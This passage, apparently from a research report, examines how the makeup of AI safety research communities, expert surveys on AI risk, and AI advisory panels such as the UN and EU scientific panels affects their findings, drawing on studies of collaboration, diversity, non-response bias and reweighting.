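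Even a generous estimate of the benefit doesn't settle whether programmes should require people to move. If Moretti's whole correlation were causal and held for safety research, someone who moved from a group of 20 to a group of 640 (five doublings) would produce about 26% more. A programme with a place for every able applicant would then get less research by requiring the move if more than about a fifth of them could not come. Programmes that turn most applicants away would lose less, because they could give the empty places to people who are nearly as good.

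### Working together at a distance

Remote work could give outsiders access to a hub's projects without the move. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, which *Nature* published the following year, compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They used a "disruption" score, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it built on:

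D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score uses three counts of later papers, where F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. The share of papers with a score above zero fell from 28% to 22% as the distance between team members rose from zero to over 600 kilometres. Most of that gap came from other differences between the teams. With controls for field, period, team size and the individual authors, among other things, the share fell from 20.4% to 19.5%.

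The way the score is calculated could produce a drop of less than one percentage point. Suppose that 30 later papers cite an article alone, 10 cite it with one of its references, and 60 cite only the references. Its score is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. Now suppose the article had listed ten more references. If 15 of the 30 papers also cite one of these, and 100 further papers cite only the added references, the score becomes (15 − 25)/200, or −0.05, and the article counts as the opposite of disruptive even though its ideas are the same.

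*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) found this effect in about 47 million publications. On average, the score turned negative at about 11 references. Larger teams cite more. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, the well-known advantage of small teams reversed. They did not study distance, but the controls that Lin and colleagues name do not include reference-list length. If remote teams cite more, some or all of the remaining gap may be an artefact.

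Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defend the score in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They report that small teams keep their advantage after allowing for reference length, and that judging papers after only five years hides this advantage. Huang and Xie found the reverse over every period from two to thirty years. Their replacement score also identified Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs more reliably, which is a good reason to prefer it. Applying the new score to the same remote and local teams could settle the question about distance.

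In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) used a stronger design and found less discouraging results for recent years. They followed fixed sets of co-authors and compared their papers before and after the team split between institutions. Averaged over sixty years, a split lowered the chance of disruptive work by about 2 percentage points, from a typical level of 10%. In the 2010s, this disadvantage faded and then became a small advantage. They attribute the change to tools such as Zoom, Slack and shared online documents, and found that splits did less harm when members lived in countries with good broadband. Teams do not split at random, and these figures use the same disputed score. But narrow-sense AI safety developed almost entirely after 2010, so the recent reversal is more relevant to it than the sixty-year average.

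The remote-team study also used statements of who did what in 89,575 papers from four journals, which do not depend on the score. The same scientist helped conceive the research in 63% of local projects but only 51% of remote ones. Seniority made little difference to who planned research together in local teams. In remote teams, two authors with equal citations conceived the work together 33% of the time, compared with 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, likewise describes the effect of distance as strongest for junior researchers.

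Contribution statements are self-reported, and a senior author may recruit a distant junior researcher because the team needs a technical job done. Still, the finding suggests that a remote fellowship could admit an able engineer in Lagos and leave her running experiments that someone in Berkeley designed. Organisers could check for this by comparing how often remote and resident fellows propose their own projects.

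The pandemic forced nearly everyone to work remotely at once, but the effect of remote work on research is hard to separate from other changes in 2020, such as what people worked on and how much they published. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, used 1.6 million preprints and found that after 2020 collaborations spread over greater distances and citations in the first year fell. They suspect that the loss of chance meetings lowered quality, but their study compares periods, so the other changes could also explain the fall. If distance were to blame, citations should have fallen more for scattered teams than for local ones.

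### Mixed teams and unusual ideas

Brookings gives three reasons for spreading AI development to more places: industries there could use local knowledge, poorer regions would share in the growth, and a wider range of people would make systems safer. To support the third, it cites a study of diagnostic models in which 71% of the patient data came from California, Massachusetts or New York. Such models may work badly for patients in other states. But a team in Boston could fix this by obtaining records from Iowa, so the example supports having researchers in more places only if people in Boston tend not to notice that the data is missing.

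Studies of teams test more directly whether different people produce different work. In *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) found that medical papers by mixed-gender teams were more novel and more highly cited than papers by all-male or all-female teams. The advantage was larger in more balanced teams, and it appeared in small and large teams across 45 subfields. It also remained when they compared the same researchers in different teams, so it cannot be explained simply by better scientists joining mixed teams.

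Comparing the same people across projects cannot rule out differences between the projects. A well-funded trial that needs many specialists may end up with a mixed-gender team and would attract citations anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore call gender balance a "correlate" of good work. *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* (Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of ecologists' working groups, reported 34% more citations for mixed author teams, but it was also observational.

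Researchers can assign people to teams in experiments, but they rarely do so for scientific work. In 2013 Sander Hoogendoorn and colleagues published a field experiment in which teams of business students in Amsterdam ran small companies for a year. The researchers set the mix of men and women in each team, and balanced teams had higher sales and profits than teams dominated by men. This is causal evidence, but selling products is very different from judging whether an AI model is scheming.

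Reviews of the wider literature are much less encouraging than these examples. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* describes positive, negative and null effects of gender diversity on creativity. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* cites a study in which the link between a team's gender mix and its performance disappeared once members' individual ability was controlled for. *The Team Science Readiness Framework for scientific research collaboration* reports that differences in expertise and education help teams, while differences in race or gender alone do not. This fits the theoretical argument that a group gains from variety only when its members think differently about the task.

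Whether members' differences coincide may also matter. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* lists conditions under which other researchers expect demographic variety to help, including equal standing between members and the absence of "fault lines", where several differences coincide. An AI panel on which all the engineers come from California and all the lawyers from Africa would have such a line. Its members could easily come to see each other as two camps, whereas a panel with engineers and lawyers from both places would have no obvious dividing line.

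In *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, Specht and Crowston (2022) studied 22 scientific working groups. More diverse groups published more and were cited more, mainly because they drew on more disciplines, but their members were less satisfied and thought their groups less effective. The sample is small, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that organisers should not judge a mixed panel only by asking its members how it went.

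Geographically diverse teams seem to attract attention more reliably than they produce original work. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* found that, of the kinds of diversity it examined, geographical diversity had the most consistent link with citations. It also cites earlier research in which international teams' work was cited more but was less novel and more conventional. Part of the gain in citations may come from having colleagues in several countries who know about the paper.

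Bas Hofstra and colleagues (2020) studied whose new ideas other scholars take up, among nearly all of the 1.2 million people who received doctorates in the United States between 1977 and 2015. They used software to find pairs of concepts that a dissertation was the first to connect, then counted how often later authors made the same connection. Women and members of racial minorities made more new connections, but other scholars used theirs less often. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the position of women of colour in universities, also reports that the odds of becoming faculty were about 5% lower for women and 25% lower for under-represented minorities.

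*Harassment as a consequence and cause of inequality in academia* presents the result as one of several signs that academia undervalues these groups. The connections may also have differed in kind. Hofstra and colleagues found that women more often linked distant concepts, and other scholars tend to use such links less, whoever proposes them. Some new connections may also simply be poor. The study is observational and cannot fully separate prejudice from differences in the ideas. Under either explanation, admitting more outsiders to AI safety would do little for the field's judgment if established members kept citing one another.

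### Star scientists and the people they keep out

The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied how a field changes when it loses its leading figure. They compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived. The timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a subfield, so later differences are likely to be effects of the loss.

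After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about a fifth less in the subfield, while other scientists published about 9% more. Many of these other scientists were new to the area and drew on different earlier research. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited, so the field had been missing good work.

Few of the stars controlled grants or journals when they died, which suggests that most had not deliberately shut anyone out. Outsiders may have seen little point in challenging the leader of a field. Fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's collaborators still held influential posts or where the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group.

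This is probably the best causal evidence that a tight community can discourage useful outsiders. It applies only partly to AI safety, which has a few very prominent people but is young and growing quickly, and the share of its conference papers with links to the organised community has already fallen. Location is also the wrong thing to look at, because a star in the life sciences can dominate a subject whose researchers live on four continents. A funder who wanted to bring in outsiders without waiting for a leading figure to die could reserve some grants for people who have never worked with the leading figures.

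### Reviewers who know the work

Excluding insiders from a panel has a drawback, which Danielle Li measured in a 2017 study of about 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. For each application, she counted the reviewers who had cited the applicant's earlier research, a sign that reviewer and applicant worked on related subjects.

Li compared applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent panel members, who have more influence than temporary ones. She kept the total the same because reviewers may cite an applicant for being good. Applicants with the same total should be about equally good, so an advantage for those cited by more permanent members would point to favouritism. Each extra permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by about 2%.

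Li then asked whether those reviewers could also tell good proposals from bad ones. She measured quality by the papers and citations that the proposed research later produced, even if it had not won the grant. Reviewers knew more about work close to their own and judged its quality more accurately. The gain from expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so replacing them with impartial strangers might have led to worse decisions.

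Insiders are sometimes harsher reviewers than outsiders. In a 2016 experiment at a leading research university, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 142 reviewers to medical research proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They also marked down highly novel proposals, which would count against outsiders with unfamiliar ideas. Specialists may see more faults in work they understand, whereas Li's reviewers may have been defending subjects they wanted funded.

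Both studies are evidence against barring anyone with ties to a hub from a panel on AI risk. People who have run tests on advanced models are likely to know which results are fragile. But the bias in Li's study was a preference for certain topics, and an employee with shares in an AI company has a much larger interest in the verdict. We can't tell from either study how much expertise would make up for that interest. A panel could still use some of these employees' expertise by letting them give evidence and answer questions while others write the conclusions.

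### Who writes the climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has tried for more than thirty years to broaden its body of experts, which advises governments. Volunteer scientists write its reports. Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the panel's elected leadership chooses among the nominees.

The first four assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) drew heavily on rich countries. Claudia Ho-Lem and colleagues (2011) found that nearly half of the world's countries had never supplied an author. Countries supplied more authors if they were richer, were more populous, used English, or had more people who had been to university. Countries therefore could not respond equally to a call for nominations, since those with few climate scientists had few people to nominate.

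The IPCC's announcements of its selected experts show substantial change since then:

| Assessment | Experts chosen | From developing countries and economies in transition | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (chosen in 2010) | 831 | 37% | 21% |
| Sixth (2018) | 721 | 44% | 33% |
| Seventh (2025) | 664 | 51% | 46% |

Whether 51% is enough depends on what it is compared with. The countries in that column have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so they remain under-represented relative to population, though they are probably over-represented relative to their share of published climate research. The category includes China, India and Brazil, which have many scientists, so its share can grow without any new authors from small, poor countries.

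Experts counted under different countries can also share an education. Esteve Corbera and colleagues (2016) traced the careers of the researchers who wrote the IPCC's fifth assessment report on how to limit climate change. Universities in the United States and Britain had trained a dominant share of them, including many from other parts of the world. A Kenyan economist with a doctorate from London, for example, would count towards Africa in the panel's figures, but she may have learned the same models from the same teachers as her British colleagues. A small group of the researchers also regularly wrote papers together, and economists, engineers and natural scientists far outnumbered humanities scholars.

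Corbera and colleagues concluded that wider geographical participation may bring fewer new viewpoints than people expect. They did not test whether shared training led to mistakes, and someone who studied in London can still know about farming in Kenya. AI panels could record where members trained and who their co-authors are, as well as their nationality. This would take little effort and would show whether, for example, members from 30 countries had all trained in the same five departments.

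Joining a panel also doesn't guarantee influence over its work. Miriam Gay-Antaki and Diana Liverman (2018) gathered responses from over 100 women who had been IPCC authors. Many described a good experience and felt able to influence the report, while others said that some women went unheard. The obstacles were often limited English, nationality, race or a discipline with low standing, rather than gender. Women who had left in frustration may have been less likely to reply, so the problems could be worse than reported.

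None of these studies tested whether the reports became more accurate as their authors became more varied. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists, including the IPCC's authors, had often underestimated the pace of change because of professional norms of restraint and caution. Scientists learn those norms in Nairobi as well as in London, so recruiting authors from more places may not correct the bias. To find out whether wider membership helped, researchers could compare the projections in successive reports with what later happened, allowing for improvements in data and models. They could then check whether the underestimates shrank in the chapters whose authors had changed most.

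## Surveys of AI experts: who answers and whether it matters

Surveys are the cheapest way to consult many AI experts, and journalists often quote the average answers as the view of the whole field. Unlike IPCC authors, respondents do not have to agree on a text. The organisers combine their separate answers, so the result may depend on who replies.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which each expert sees the group's earlier answers before answering again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

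For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was giving it a 20% chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five most severe risks if companies and governments add no new safeguards:

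| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts who claimed to know the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
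| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

The five averages differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They expected cost-effective safeguards to reduce every risk but to leave five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power.

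NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that more than 270 international experts had put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10%. The study contains no such estimate. In it, 18 separate risks each reached the 10% level, and experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. Only 34 of the 272 said they knew about environmental harm. The study can also count a financial loss as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

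Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who study a risk may be especially worried about it. One question provides a rough check, because every expert could choose three top concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first and centralisation of power second, much as in the severity ratings. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns and only 20th in severity. The two questions differed in wording as well as in who answered, so this gap is only weak evidence that the choice of raters mattered.

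Saeri and colleagues list a region for 211 of the experts. Of these, 43.1% were from North America, 36.0% from Europe, 8.1% from Asia and 0.9% (two people) from Africa. Women made up 26.4% of the experts who stated their gender. Of the experts whose type of employer was recorded, nine (4.0%) worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems.

The paper gives results by risk, by economic sector and by type of organisation affected, but not by the experts' own region, gender or employer. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a different mix of experts would have ranked the risks differently. The data are public, so others could check this if the files include those details.

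### How a panel becomes unbalanced

Survey organisers start with a sampling frame, the list of people they might invite. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of the longest-running large survey of AI researchers, which began in 2016. AI Impacts is based in Berkeley, but its frame consists of people anywhere in the world who publish at leading AI venues, which leaves out those who don't publish. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers think the sample probably underrepresents staff at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

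Other organisers choose experts one by one. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) listed 303 people to ask about 27 measures that AI developers could take against large-scale risks. They found these people through influential papers, recommendations and their own professional networks. About 91% lived in the United States, the European Union or Britain, so most of the geographical imbalance was there before anyone replied.

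A hub can also influence the questions. Before the main survey, 15 people at a conference of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI rated an earlier list of 37 measures, and Uuk and colleagues used their ratings to revise the list. Respondents elsewhere could suggest additions in a comment box, but they rated only the measures on the final list.

Most experts invited to take part in surveys about AI do not respond. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) drew 120 participants from 8,000 machine-learning authors, each offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes of their time. About one in ten people responded to each of the surveys in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) and *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), which ranks topics for technical research. The response rate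 was slightly higher in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026).

| Survey | Invited | Took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | 303 | 76 | 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues, tracked invitations only | 826 | 163 | 20% |
| Loth and colleagues | 454 | 54 | 12% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 | 53 | 10% |
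| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% |

Uuk and colleagues published the make-up of both their invitation list and their respondents, so readers can work out who declined. About 6 of 52 people from industry answered (12%), compared with 31 of 114 academics (27%) and 30 of 103 people from non-profits (29%). Roughly 20% of women and 25% of men answered, though a few respondents did not state their gender. Americans answered least often of any regional group (19%), while 9 of the 28 people from outside the United States, the European Union and Britain replied (32%). Non-response made the panel slightly more international but left it with very few people from companies.

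A low response rate does not make a survey wrong by itself. Suppose that a share r of the people invited reply, that their average answer is R, and that the others would have given an average of N. The average for everyone invited is rR + (1 − r)N, so the survey's error from non-response is:

R − [rR + (1 − r)N] = (1 − r)(R − N)

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an average chance of 18.3% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If the 90% who did not reply would have averaged 10%, the true average is 10.8% and the survey's is 7.5 points too high. If they would also have averaged 18.3%, there is no error. With a response rate of 1.5%, almost all of the difference between the averages of those who answered and those who didn't would become error in the survey's average.

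Survey organisers rarely know what non-respondents think, but they can compare them with respondents on other characteristics. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics the organisers could check, but worried and unworried researchers of the same age, country and seniority might still reply at different rates. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. He takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That inference is weaker if researchers who sympathise with the campaigners were more likely to answer.

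Self-selection can be extreme. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, which used a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who goes to such events.

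Surveys of AI researchers in general, by contrast, may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Such people might expect AI to advance quickly and still fear the results, so the same sample could exaggerate both the speed of progress and the danger.

Referrals and open calls help organisers reach people they don't know, but they can also fill a panel with colleagues of those already on it. In the Delphi study, 163 people came through direct invitations or nominations by participants. The other 109 or so came through a public sign-up form or the team's outreach to its professional networks. Many panellists became co-authors, so the author list gives a rough idea of whom these methods reached. It leans more towards MIT, where the study was partly based, than towards the hubs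 that critics usually name. Of the 183 authors outside the core team, 16 give an address at MIT, nine at Oxford, five at Berkeley and apparently none at the University of Toronto.

Loth and colleagues invited respondents to forward their survey but don't know how many did, so the true response rate is probably below 12%. None of their 54 respondents was based in Africa or Latin America.

Agreement in the last round of a Delphi study may also be partly due to an information cascade, because each expert has already seen the group's earlier answers.

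### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Organisers can try to correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting it, which means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. Africa has about 18.8% of the world's population, so if the Delphi panel were weighted by each region's population, its two African experts would each carry about 9.4% of the total weight.

Reweighting makes the average less precise, because it then depends heavily on a few people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people whose average would be just as precise. If a region has a share W of the population and n respondents, and opinions vary equally within every region, then:

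effective sample size = 1 / Σ(W²/n)

To see why, let σ² be the variance of opinions within each region. The average of n people from a region has variance σ²/n, and giving it weight W multiplies that variance by W². Adding up the regions gives the variance of the weighted average, σ²Σ(W²/n). An ordinary sample of m people has variance σ²/m, and the effective sample size is the m that makes the two variances equal.

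The table applies this to the Delphi panel, using rounded shares of the world's 2025 population from the United Nations' 2024 estimates. It counts western Asia as the Middle East and leaves out one expert whose region was "other".

| Region | Experts | Share of world population | W²/n | Weight of one expert (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia without the Middle East | 17 | 55.0% | 0.0178 | 6.8 |
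| Africa | 2 | 18.8% | 0.0177 | 19.7 |
| Europe | 76 | 9.0% | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | 8.1% | 0.0022 | 5.7 |
| North America | 91 | 4.7% | under 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Middle East | 6 | 3.8% | 0.0002 | 1.3 |
| Oceania | 15 | 0.6% | under 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Total | 210 | 100% | 0.0380 | |

The weights would reduce the effective sample size to 1/0.0380, or about 26. For a statement that half the panel agreed with, the margin of error would grow from about 7 percentage points to about 19. Each African expert would count roughly 180 times as much as each North American. If one of the two African experts changed an estimate from 10% to 50%, the panel's average would rise by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 without weights.

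Recruiting 91 more North Americans would leave the effective sample size at 26, whereas recruiting 28 more Africans would raise it to 46. When O'Brien and colleagues saw that some research areas had few responses, they invited 45 more specialists in those areas. Organisers could do the same for regions while a survey is still open.

Reweighting reduces precision much less when the smaller group is reasonably large. The Delphi panel has 71 women and 184 men, so giving each sex half the total weight would leave an effective sample of 205 out of 255.

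The formula deals only with precision, and two African respondents would be a poor basis for conclusions about Africa even if precision did not matter. They are not a random sample, and whatever led them to a survey run from MIT and Queensland, such as fluent English or a colleague abroad, may also have influenced their opinions. Africa has 54 countries, and a bank's risk manager in Johannesburg may know little about how officials in Niger use AI. If the two respondents disagreed, nobody could tell whose view was more typical.

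Weighting by population also treats expert opinion as if it were public opinion. At best, the two respondents could represent African experts on AI risk, not all 1.5 billion people in Africa.

### Whether specialists differ from other researchers

The clearest differences in the surveys are between areas of work. Field asked AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but that cannot be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

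The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. These are average levels of agreement with three of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
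| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On these figures, a panel with nine academics for every safety researcher would average 3.10 on the first statement, close to neutral. With equal numbers of each, the average would fall to 2.42, towards disagreement, without any change in individual members' views.

The safety group is tiny, however. Its averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven people answered, and most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship in Cambridge. The results also cannot show that learning about safety makes people worried, because worried people may read more about it and the fellowship probably attracted applicants who already took the risk seriously. All three groups agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned, so they disagree more about how large the danger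 is than about whether to consider it.

A handful of respondents can also decide a ranking. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the research topic judged most promising was how new abilities emerge as AI models grow. Only three people rated its importance, and all gave it 5 out of 5. If one of them had given it 3, the topic would have dropped out of the top five.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The three highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg. Those three answers would add about four percentage points to the group's average, and are a sign that similar views can cluster in a department far from AI safety centres such as Berkeley.

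### The gap between Asia and North America

The best-known regional difference comes from the first AI Impacts survey, in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers in 2016 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this in about 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America in about 74. The whole sample gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2061. A sample made up only of the North American group would have given a date of about 2090, and one made up only of the Asian group about 2046.

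In later rounds, the whole sample's date moved towards the earlier one, to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions stayed nearly identical. By 2024 the typical researcher expected such machines within 18 years, so the old gap of 44 years is very unlikely to have stayed that large.

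This suggests that the forecast from a 2016 sample with fewer researchers educated in Asia would have needed even more revision. It does not show that those researchers were right, since the machines do not yet exist. The change over time may also partly reflect a change in the sample, because AI Impacts drew from more conferences in 2023.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than where respondents studied. In the 2024 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. A survey with a carefully chosen mix of countries could therefore still mislead readers if it asked only one of these questions.

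### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Superforecasters have an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, and most do not work on AI. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. About four in ten of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. The gap in forecasts could therefore come from differences in specialist knowledge, forecasting skill or social circles.

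Tournament participants also estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and AI specialists at 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, but one result is weak evidence about which group is right on extinction.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 of when AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. For the end of 2026, all three groups gave median forecasts that AI would complete tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours at the same success rate. Changing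 the mix of these groups on a panel would have made little difference to the short-term forecast but could have moved the longer-term one by several years.

The public is more worried about harm from AI than experts are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked their 120 experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging, and more of them wanted to slow AI development. Yet both groups saw existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging if they occurred. Adding members of the public to such a panel would raise its alarm more than it would change its priorities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist.

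### Which population should a survey represent?

The group a survey should represent depends on how the survey will be used. If the aim is legitimacy, that group is everyone whom AI affects, and organisers should survey the public directly instead of reweighting experts by country. Public surveys also need to cover the relevant countries, because a poll of American voters does not measure what Nigerians think.

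The public's claim is strongest on questions of value. Saeri and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of disagreement in their survey. Disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk is largely factual, so better evidence could settle it, while disagreement about who should be responsible is largely about values.

A survey of all AI researchers is the best way to find out what AI researchers think. Its sampling frame is explicit, so others can check and reuse it, and it includes people who did not choose to study AI's dangers. But many respondents know little about the risks in question, as Field's results suggest, and knowing how to train a model does not make someone a good judge of whether it could help to build a weapon.

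Specialists in each risk are a natural choice for accurate judgment. Saeri and colleagues chose them because comparing 24 risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack, though they accepted that forecasters might give more realistic probabilities. A panel of specialists may be skewed towards concern, because the people most worried about a risk are more likely to specialise in it and to answer surveys about it. Including only well-known specialists may also favour people connected to the hubs. The best safeguard is to include some questions whose answers will be known within a year or two, and then compare how accurate each group was.

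Organisers can serve all three purposes better by publishing each group's answers separately, with the number of respondents in each. Uuk and colleagues did this by field of expertise, showing which measures each kind of specialist preferred. The Delphi team could start with the question on top concerns, which was open to every expert, and compare the 17 from Asia with the 91 from North America. With so few Asian respondents, a gap of less than about 22 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

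## AI advisory panels: selection rules, members and influence

A panel that issues one report has to settle its members' differences first, whereas a survey organiser can publish each group's answers separately. The panel's report therefore depends on who picks the members, who writes the draft and who decides which subjects to cover. Four bodies assign these roles in very different ways.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI every year. The European Commission's scientific panel helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The International AI Safety Report, which came out of a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023, reviews research on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce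 large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, grades AI companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index.

### Who chooses the members

| Body | Who nominates | Who appoints | Balance | Who writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, 40 members | Experts apply; governments may also nominate | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | At most two members per nationality or affiliation; regional and gender balance | The members, under two elected co-chairs |
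| EU panel, 60 members | Experts apply | European Commission | One to three nationals per country; no current ties to AI providers | For each task, a rapporteur and two contributors picked by the Commission |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers | Britain commissioned the chair, who leads a separate writing team | One adviser per government or body | The chair and 33 writers |
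| AI Safety Index, 7 reviewers | FLI | FLI | AI researchers and governance experts | FLI sets the questions and averages the reviewers' grades |

The UN held the most open competition. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, a five-week call in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat. The Secretary-General recommended 19 women and 21 men, chosen for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions, levels of development and gender.

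In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Choosing different members could not have met that objection, so the vote is weak evidence against the claim that wider membership wins acceptance. Two Americans still serve on the panel because members sit in a personal capacity.

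The EU's rules are the most detailed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the European Commission to appoint one to three nationals of each EU country and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. At least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of these countries. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

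On the European Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members come from eligible countries, one more than the four-fifths rule requires. Every one of the 27 EU countries has at least one member and seven have the maximum of three, but Liechtenstein has none.

These quotas apply to nationality, not workplace. Marius Hobbhahn is one of three Germans on the panel and Charlotte Stix one of two Austrians, but both are from Apollo Research, which was founded in London. Jacob Hilton, a British member, runs the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. The UN's cap on shared affiliation would bar a third person from Apollo, but the EU's regulation has no such cap.

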